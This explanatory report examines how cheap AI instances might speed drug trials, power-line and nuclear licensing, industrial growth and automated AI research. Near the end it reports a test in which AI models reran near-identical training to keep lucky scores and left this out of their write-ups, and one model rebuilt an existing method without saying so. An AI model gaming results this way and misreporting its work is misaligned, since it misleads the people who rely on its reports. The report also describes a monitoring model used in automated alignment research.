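Running more trials at once takes more volunteers. If a country has 10,000 people with a rare disease and 5% of them join trials, they can fill only two trials of 250 people, however many promising drugs companies have. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could help by reading medical records to find suitable patients, which takes hospital staff a lot of time. If that doubled the number who joined, four trials could run. Patients would still have to live near a trial site and be willing to risk getting a placebo.

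Some delays come from rules that governments can change. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. In the United States, a company usually needs approval from a review board and must also submit an application to the Food and Drug Administration. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast as American sites.

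A 2022 US law ended the requirement to test drugs on animals before people, and in 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out many animal tests for antibody drugs. Both changes give drug developers more room to use computer models and cultured cells instead. They do not make those substitutes better at predicting what happens in a patient, so the problem Scannell and Bosley described remains.

### Rentosertib and other AI-designed drugs

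The best-known AI-designed medicine tested so far is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The AI systems were specialised, so the project is better evidence about AI drug design than about what a million copies of a general-purpose AI could do.

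*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the early work, from target to a candidate for animal safety tests, took about 18 months. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*. The reported cost was only about $150,000, but *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that both the time and the cost are the industry's own figures.

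*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients, which followed a phase I trial in 78 healthy people. The phase IIa trial enrolled 71 people at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Participants took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks, and could keep taking their usual medicines.

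The trial mainly tested safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as well tolerated, with rare cases of liver problems and diarrhoea. The trial also measured how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. On average, this volume rose by 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*).

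The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but with only about 18 people in each group, it could be partly or wholly due to chance. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports a 95% confidence interval of −116.1 to 75.6 millilitres for the placebo group. If results in the high-dose group varied about as much, the interval for the difference would run from roughly −17 to 254 millilitres, which would be consistent with no benefit. Xu and colleagues call for longer trials with more patients.

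Insilico plans a phase III trial. Even if the trial succeeds, the drug may be hard to sell because the two existing treatments will soon lose patent protection and become cheaper, according to Drug Discovery News' *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*.

Other results have been mixed. An eczema treatment from BenevolentAI failed a phase IIa trial in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels when longer-term data didn't confirm early signs of benefit. But in December 2025 Takeda reported success in phase III for zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that other companies had designed with the help of physics simulations and machine learning.

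Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecast that AI was unlikely to lead to approved medicines by 2030 under current rules, because any drug approved by then would already be in development. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill designed partly with AI, could prove that wrong if it is approved by then, depending on how much of a drug's design has to come from AI for it to count. It would still have gone through the same years of trials as other psoriasis pills.

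## Building power plants and grid lines

One American power line took 20 years from first plans to full operation, although engineers have long known how to put up towers and string cable between them. Getting permission took most of that time, and it involves an enormous amount of reading and writing. AI instances can read and write for almost nothing, so a power line might seem much easier to speed up than a medicine, which needs clinical trials.

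### Twenty years for one line

The SunZia line carries electricity about 550 miles from a huge wind farm in New Mexico to Arizona, and most of that power goes on to California. Planning began in 2006. The line and wind farm became fully operational in June 2026 (Groom, 2026, *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades*).

*SunZia Wind and Transmission project brings sustainable power to Southwest US* (Parent, Symank and Bond, 2025), written by three engineers who worked on such lines in the industry, reports that developing the route and getting permits took 17 years. Design and construction took six years, partly overlapping with the permitting, and only two of those six were spent on field work. More than 2,000 people worked on the project at its peak. The line has nearly 2,200 towers and poles, some in places that crews could reach only by helicopter.

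*U.S. Senator Martin Heinrich's Work to Deliver on the Promise*, a history of the permits by his office, shows what took up the years. The right-hand column gives an estimate of what could have changed if desk work had been free.

| Years | What happened | What AI instances could have sped up |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012 | The Bureau of Land Management, which runs federal land, studied routes and published a draft environmental report | Most of the drafting, but not the field surveys |
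| 2012–2014 | The Pentagon withdrew its support because of nearby missile tests, then accepted a plan to bury five miles of the line | Very little |
| 2015 | The federal government approved the route | – |
| 2015–2020 | New Mexico's regulator dismissed an application that was too vague about the route; the developer consulted conservation groups, studied cranes and proposed a new route | The maps and the application, but not the talks or the birdwatching |
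| 2020–2023 | State and federal agencies reviewed the new route | The drafting, but not the 90 days for public comment |

Free instances might have saved a few of the 17 years. The clearest case where they could have helped is the regulator's complaint about missing detail, because software can compare thousands of possible routes with maps of land ownership, wildlife and steep ground. But the Pentagon's objection came from a conflict between two parts of the government over the same piece of desert, and better drafting would not have settled it.

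Finally, in 2024, two Native American tribes and two conservation groups sued the Interior Department over the SunZia transmission project, arguing that it had not properly consulted the tribes about the historic San Pedro Valley (Montoya Bryan, *Appeals court revives challenge to $10B SunZia energy transmission project*). A judge dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived it in May 2025, when construction was well under way (Bloomberg Law, *SunZia Transmission Case Survives Timing Issue on Appeal*, 2025). Cheap AI instances can help both sides write their arguments, but judges still have to hear them.

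### Permits are slow but cheap

SunZia's developer raised about $11 billion for the wind farm and line together, $8.8 billion of it in loans, as Saul (2023), in *The biggest clean energy project in U.S. history just raised $11 billion*, reported. A budget from Clean Line (2015) for a similar line, 720 miles long and ending in Tennessee, shows how the money divides:

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
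| Building the line | $1,439 million | 64% |
| Converter stations at the ends and along the way | $700 million | 31% |
| Non-refundable upgrades to existing grids | $68 million | 3% |
| Development | $55 million | 2% |

The budget does not separate materials from labour or list any interest. If all the development work had been free, the project would have cost only about 2% less.

Delay adds a separate cost. Heinrich told Groom that SunZia should have taken five or six years to get "to the right answer", instead of 17. If investors discount future income at 5% a year, opening a line 11 years late cuts its value today by about 42%. Once construction starts, they also pay interest, which at 6% on $8.8 billion is $528 million a year, almost ten times Clean Line's whole development budget. Saving a year can therefore be worth far more than saving the salaries of everyone who does the paperwork.

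AI that costs little to run can also reduce the large items in the budget. Placing towers farther apart means fewer towers, but the cable sags more, so each tower has to be taller and stronger. Engineers have to try many layouts to find the cheapest. At SunZia's wind farm, they saved an estimated $45 million by combining buried and overhead cables instead of burying them all, Parent and colleagues write. AI copies could try many more layouts, though $45 million is only 0.4% of the project's $11 billion cost.

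### Why American nuclear plants became so expensive

Desk work makes up much more of the cost of a nuclear plant. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues studied five decades of American cost data in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). For all four of the most common designs, costs rose as more plants were built, although engineers usually expect the tenth plant of a design to cost less than the first. In three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

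To find out why, Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, which cover everything except the plant's own materials, equipment and construction labour, accounted for 72% of the increase. The items that grew most included head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The causes given in a government database from the time include new safety rules, design changes during construction, and parts that did not fit together on site.

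Construction workers also got less done. According to interviews from the period, they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials, tools or another crew. Missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time, or about 20% of all scheduled hours. If AI instances had planned deliveries so that crews never waited for materials or tools, productive time could have risen from 25% to 45% of scheduled hours, and each worker would have done about 1.8 times as much.

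Safety rules explain only part of the rise in nuclear construction costs. The containment building is the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interrupting the work. A newer design also needed a steel shell five times as thick. AI can't eliminate a reactor's need for steel, although better engineering might find a design that uses less.

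### A nuclear plant with free engineers

The 72% is a share of the cost increase, not of a plant's total cost. If a plant's construction cost doubled from $4 billion to $8 billion, indirect costs would account for $2.88 billion of the increase. Instances could do much of the design, purchasing and scheduling, but a supervisor has to check that welds are sound, and payroll taxes fall only if fewer people are on the payroll. If instances removed half of the increase in indirect costs, construction would cost $6.56 billion, or 18% less.

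Interest then has to be added. It made up about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35% for those begun a decade earlier. The table shows the total at each share:

| | Construction | Total if interest is 65% | Total if interest is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | $8.0 billion | $22.9 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Half the indirect increase removed | $6.6 billion | $18.7 billion | $10.1 billion |
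| All of it removed | $5.1 billion | $14.6 billion | $7.9 billion |

Returning interest to its old share would save $10.6 billion, more than the $8.2 billion from removing the entire increase in indirect costs. AI could not do this alone, because interest depends on lenders' rates as well as construction time. But if instances can prevent a year of rework by finding a badly placed pipe before workers pour concrete around it, that may be their most valuable contribution.

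Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated that automating work on site and managing it better would cut the cost of the containment building by 34%, and that using stronger steel and concrete would cut it by 37%. With either change, the building would still cost more than it did in 1976.

The same reactor can cost much more in one country than in another. The trade magazine POWER cites construction costs, before interest, of €7,575 per kilowatt for a French plant and €2,900 for a Chinese plant with the same technology. Wages explain some of the gap, but the gap also suggests that French builders could save a lot without a new reactor design.

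### AI-written safety documents

A regulator has to approve a reactor before anyone builds it. The American company NuScale spent $500 million and seven years licensing its design, according to *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026).

Idaho National Laboratory tested how much of the writing AI could do. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a Microsoft tool to write one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The chapter mentioned 600 megawatts of heat, although the test site can only host reactors of up to 20. It also described emergency cooling systems that belong to other kinds of reactor and included bits of conversation between the AI agents.

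The laboratory's safety analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time needed to write the document, but nobody timed them finishing it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was already old, because the government's secure computing service had not yet approved a newer model, so the errors are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

In a second test, an AI tool from the company Everstar converted an existing safety analysis into part of a licence application. The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the tool produced 208 pages in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert compared the quality to a first draft. The tool sometimes confused a safety limit with the range in which equipment normally operates, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). Someone who confuses the two could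 think a reactor is safe at a temperature that would damage it.

Six weeks is less than 2% of NuScale's seven years. Faster drafting saves more time if one team would otherwise write many such documents one after another, but much of the delay comes from questions and answers between the company and the regulator. Dave's group at Argonne National Laboratory analysed more than 1,200 documents from the licensing of advanced reactors and found that 95% of these exchanges raised no issue that would block approval.

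Dave therefore proposes that AI agents settle the routine questions and leave the serious ones to people. He estimates that licensing would then take 15 months and cost $28 million. His conclusions also give a more modest saving of 65% of the time and up to 77% of the labour. Both estimates depend on the regulator letting software close a question. If the regulator asks for more analysis because analysis has become cheaper, some of the saving will disappear.

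### Objections for £45

People who want to stop a project can use the same tools. In England, local residents can comment on a planning application, and council planning officers must consider relevant points. The Negotiator's *'Supercharged' AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes Objector, a British service that reads an application and writes "policy-backed objections" within minutes for £45. Guildford Society's *Planning --- The War of the AI Tools?* adds that Objector has a £249 option for larger schemes, which neighbours can pay for together, and that residents also use ChatGPT to write many slightly different objections.

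Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system* describes a Midlands resident who sent more than 500 emails about a single housing application, all apparently written by AI. They included a 160-page report, full of errors, about a 35-page transport statement. Another objector accidentally sent the council their whole conversation with ChatGPT. After it wrote a letter about their own concerns, they had asked whether there was anything else to add, and it suggested flood risk and heritage.

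A council gives an argument the same weight whether it arrives once or 500 times, but its officers still have to read and record every email. At ten minutes each, 500 emails take 83 hours, or more than two working weeks.

Planning officers have AI tools too. *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI* (2025) describes one that University of Liverpool researchers built with Cambridge's planning authority to summarise public comments, some of which run to over 100 pages. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a British housing ministry blog post from MHCLG Digital, reports that in a first trial AI cut the time needed to analyse one set of responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then saw efficiency gains of around 90%.

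If summaries cut the reading time per page to a tenth, a tenfold increase in objections would cancel out the time saved. A summary can also leave out the one email in 500 that mentions a real underground stream, and an officer who relies on it may make a decision that a court overturns.

Some of the extra objections are useful. Most neighbours can't afford a planning consultant, as a developer can, so a £45 letter may let neighbours make a good argument for the first time. Conservation groups' objections to SunZia helped produce a route that disturbed less wild land. But a useless objection now costs about the same to send as a useful one.

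### Who must decide, and by when

When both sides can produce unlimited text, the rules determine how long a decision takes. Longwall suggests that England could set word limits and firm closing dates for comments, which councils currently accept at any time. The national body that hears planning appeals already asks people to declare their use of AI and take responsibility for the facts. A word limit would exclude the 160-page report, but it would also exclude long reports that are correct.

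The United States has set an 18-month limit for licensing commercial reactor designs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ORNL, INL make deals on AI for nuclear licensing* (2025). AI can help regulators meet this kind of deadline. Without a deadline, they could spend the time AI saves on asking more questions. But a deadline also pressures them to approve designs they have not properly checked, and hurried decisions are easier to challenge in court.

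A deadline for one agency is not enough when several can stop the same project. In 2011 the Obama administration chose SunZia as one of seven power lines for faster federal coordination. The Pentagon changed its mind about the project the next year, and federal approval took until 2015. A rule that let one official settle the dispute by a fixed date might have saved more time than any number of AI copies could.

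Some officials may not want to reach a decision. Heatmap reported that the Trump administration has slowed permits for wind and solar projects, and that a federal judge ordered an end to a series of those delays. An applicant with a million AI instances would have faced them too.

### Robots that build robots

Even with permission, somebody has to put up the towers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that this limit is temporary. Both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They expect physical production to speed up in three stages:

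1. AI directs human workers. Someone with little training could do skilled work by following instructions from an AI system. This could raise physical output tenfold within a few years, according to the summary on LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025).
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots, along with the factories that make them.
3. Nanotechnology builds products from extremely small parts.

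Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later and go more slowly than progress in AI. Unlike copies of a trained model, millions of humanoid robots would take years to make, even with a perfect design. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms.

The growth rate in the second stage depends on how long a group of robots, factories, mines and power stations needs to produce a copy of itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates about a year for a fully automated economy. The estimate uses tables of what each American industry buys from the others and assumes that labour is free. For output to double in a year, every $100 of equipment must produce another $100 of equipment, plus replacements for whatever wears out.

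In Davidson and MacAskill, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, the two discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. If output doubles every d years, after t years it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d)

Over ten years, output grows about tenfold if it doubles every three years and about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. Weekly doubling could last only a short time, because one year of it would multiply output by more than four quadrillion.

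### How far the doubling could go

The nuclear interviews offer a rough test of the first stage. If workers are productive for 25% of their hours, perfect organisation can at most quadruple their output at the same pace. Increasing output tenfold would also take two and a half times as many workers, or much better tools and methods. People who lose desk jobs to AI could supply some of the labour. But American nuclear sites were unusually badly organised, so most workplaces have less idle time to recover. Ten times the output also needs far more cement and steel.

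Robots are a long way from the second stage. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely between types. A shortage of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 a year are made now. Reaching the limit would take 15 years at the average rate, or five if output doubled every year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit, but they have to build new factories first. To be of much use on a building site, the robots would also have to be able to do jobs such as pulling cable through a crowded reactor building.

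Energy would not stop the growth early. People use about 20 terawatts, and roughly 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the ground. Using all of it would allow about 12 doublings, which would take about 12 years at one doubling a year, although there would be no room left for farms and forests long before then.

Materials are a harder question. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a firm barrier. Higher prices make poorer ores worth mining and encourage people to find substitutes. But even if there is plenty of copper in the ground, there may not be enough mines to supply next year's factories. One slow mine or gear factory can hold up everything that needs its product.

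Builders also need permission to use land. Binder estimates that the economy would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation, and he argues that competition would make it hard for any country to choose slow growth. Yet an economy that doubled every year would grow about 131,000-fold in the 17 years it took to settle SunZia's route and permits. Growth that fast would require either much quicker decisions or places where builders need little permission. Factories with their own solar panels could avoid some long power lines, but they would still occupy land that somebody owns or wants to protect. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage here, because they can more easily ignore objections.

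## Automating AI research

AI research needs less permission than building infrastructure such as power lines or data centres. A company needs no planning approval to run an experiment on chips it already owns. By contrast, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Researchers also do nearly all their work at a desk. They think of a change to the way a model learns, write the code, train a model with it and study the result.

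Automating AI research also matters more than the other projects to the premise that capable instances become nearly free. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to a given ability by two-thirds each year. If AI instances sped up the research behind those algorithms, the improved models could do the next round of research even faster, in a loop called recursive self-improvement.

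### Thirty copies of every employee

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that AI had taken over every job at their company. In this scenario, 30 copies replace each employee. Each copy is as skilled as the employee but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company can do 900 times as much thinking. The copies run on additional chips, and the supply of chips for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

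Forethought summarises the answers as a pace of progress 2 to 20 times faster than today's. The individual answers varied a great deal:

| Researcher | Speed-up of a big project they had worked on | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2- to 10-fold | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8- to 11-fold, possibly much more | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
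| 4 | 10-fold | 3 years' progress in under 4 months, 10 years' in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 years' in 1 or 2 |

If 900 times as much thinking only doubles the pace of research, then by Amdahl's law about half of the original time is spent on steps that the copies can't shorten. If the pace rises 20-fold instead, that share is about 5%.

Most of the researchers thought this remaining time would be spent waiting for experiments to run. One said experiments already had to queue for chips. The copies could still get more out of each experiment by catching bugs, stopping hopeless runs early and reading the entire research literature before choosing what to try. The researchers disagreed widely about how much this would help. One thought that eliminating all bugs would make experiments 5% faster, while two others guessed two to five times faster.

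They also disagreed about replacing large experiments with small ones, with estimates ranging from 5% to tenfold. Some methods work only in large models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works with GPT-3, but one researcher doubted that it would improve the much smaller GPT-2. A team that tested the method only on small models might discard it.

Five people's guesses are weak evidence. Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also took place before AI agents were doing much of the programming at AI companies. Still, none of them expected a speed-up close to 900-fold.

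### Researchers and experiments need the same chips

The copies in the interviews had their own chips, but a real company would have to divide its chips between running AI researchers and running their experiments.

Suppose a company has a million AI researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments. If an experiment takes 1,000 chips for a day, the company can run 100 experiments a day, and each researcher gets a turn about once every 27 years. If the researchers can learn the same thing from a model small enough to train on one chip in a day, each gets a turn every ten days.

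The AI researchers use more chips than the experiments. A million of them would fill about 550,000 chips at the efficiency Epoch AI calculated for Kimi K2.6 with 25,000 tokens per request. Switching off half the researchers would free enough chips to run almost four times as many experiments, so the company might make faster progress with fewer researchers.

Experiments have so far used most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they took 90% of the computing OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, with the other 10% going to the final training of released models. But in July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI apparently considers the extra AI work a good use of its chips, though the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

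### Can thinking replace experiments?

If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder, a fixed number of chips is less of a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and the computing used for experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

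Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should have responded by buying far more computing per researcher. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

ln(computing per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of computing) + constant

One study estimated that σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, is 2.58. This means that when computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages, companies use about six times as much of it per researcher. With a σ that high, plentiful AI researchers could largely make up for scarce experiments.

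Useful experiments may have to grow as the best models do, so Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ by counting how many experiments near the size of the latest model a company could afford. By that measure, the price of experiments had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments produces no progress.

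The 27 observations are too few to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for how much computing each company used for experiments. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Both later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

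Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on less reliable data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it. A company could randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more chips to others, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the company could use AI researchers instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

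I suspect both estimates are partly right. Careful thought can replace many experiments when a small model behaves like a large one, but very few otherwise.

### When AI progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues worked out when AI research would keep accelerating without any extra people or chips. It does so if

return to research × effect of ability on research × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

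The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when training a model of a given ability takes less computing. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The effect of efficiency on ability is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, which means that tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about seven points.

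The remaining factor is the effect of ability on research. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index must increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

The available evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had not been shown to help engineers much. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

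The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported a gain of only 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give 2% to 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that figure in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They also expect the effect of each point to keep rising as models become more useful for research.

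Even if an acceleration began, it might soon stop. If a training program runs at half a chip's theoretical speed, perfect code can only double the program's speed. AI might find all such improvements quickly, and further progress would then depend on something it is worse at.

Running more copies of a model does not make it better at these harder tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

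Tadepalli's model therefore requires both that AI become able to do more kinds of research task and that each chip produce more research on the tasks AI can already do. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, as in the formula for partial automation. The company has to spread the same chips over more tasks if AI only learns new ones.

Tadepalli estimated a return for each requirement, and both returns must be above one for progress to keep accelerating. The return was 3.45 for new tasks, based on METR's time horizons, and 1.07 for output per chip, with wide uncertainty around both. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. But the model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so if thinking can't replace large experiments, 49% is too high.

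### Why a million researchers may get in each other's way

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that limits on how much research can be done in parallel could cause this delay even if every instance were an excellent researcher.

Adding an identical research team may not double discoveries the way adding an identical factory doubles robot production. The two teams may write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

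Growth models usually allow for some duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Suppose each doubling makes progress 1.4 times as fast. A million researchers would then be about 800 times as fast as one, and enough researchers could reach any speed. Trammell considers this implausible. A robot factory can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires today, because the engineers need to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

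Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has similar limits. One is that experiments have serial depth, meaning that they contain many steps that must happen one after another, which only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten. A company also couldn't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions. Storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

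The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to choose different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Carlini's 16 agents failed to divide the work when they all tried to fix the same bug in their compiler.

Trammell calls the tools and methods for dividing and recombining work parallelization technology. In simplified form,

useful research effort = the smaller of N and P

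where N is the number of researchers and P is the number that current tools can use productively at once. Suppose both start at 1,000, N grows tenfold a year and P doubles. After three years the company has a million researchers and can use only 8,000 of them.

What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly P improves:

- If P grows at least as fast as the supply of researchers, coordination never becomes the limit, and the usual models hold.
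- If P grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, but it takes longer.
- If P grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

AI teams should be easier to coordinate than human ones. New instances can start with everything existing instances have learned, without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to raise P sharply, but only once. AI researchers also won't leave to start a rival company, and each instance may improve its judgement about what to study much faster than a person would.

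The biggest weakness of AI copies today is that they think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with the physicist Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him. Developers could eventually train copies to differ from one another more than people do, since a neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

Nobody knows how fast P grows. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. Researchers could find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat work, then improve the coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. The period is fixed because ideas get harder to find as research continues, and the resulting slowdown could be mistaken for poor coordination.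 The experiment would be fairly cheap, but it would measure P only for a problem whose results are easy to measure, and the work on such a problem may be unusually easy to divide.

### Can AI invent a new training method?

AI models already do a lot of research work when success can be measured with a number. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol worked more independently, post-training Luna from a fairly vague request. Post-training teaches a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text to carry out tasks well.

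These jobs mostly involve known methods. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* compares the improvements that agents find to the apples on a tree's lower branches, which are the easiest to reach. In one project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents adjusted constants in the training code and even changed the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. The gains were real, but Karpathy did not consider the work groundbreaking research. More agents can find these easy improvements faster without finding any harder ones.

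*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reported a test of whether AI models could invent a method about as good as SDPO, a recent human invention. SDPO is a post-training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each model could use 3,000 hours on an AI chip but had no internet access.

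Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The method also seems to have been copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeatedly trained nearly identical models and kept the scores that came out highest by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). It barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own.

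Running more instances makes it easier to mistake luck for improvement. Suppose a method has no effect, and chance moves its score by about one point from run to run. The best of 1,000 runs will typically score more than three points above the average. Repeating the best run would reveal the mistake, but someone has to require that check.

Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad results. None matched the original SDPO, which suggests that carrying out a good idea is also still difficult for AI. The test covered only one invention, though, and Owen and Bye say that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

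### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, making up facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Public benchmarks already measured all ten.

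For each kind of behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked at the same time for up to 48 hours. They repeated the same cycle:

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a ranking of what the team had tried so far.
2. It chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by training on the benchmark's own questions.
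4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum that all five could read.

A method had to improve several benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues disqualified any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

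Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had worked for an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five of them working that long cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips for training. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, eight hours of a person's time cost $1,200.

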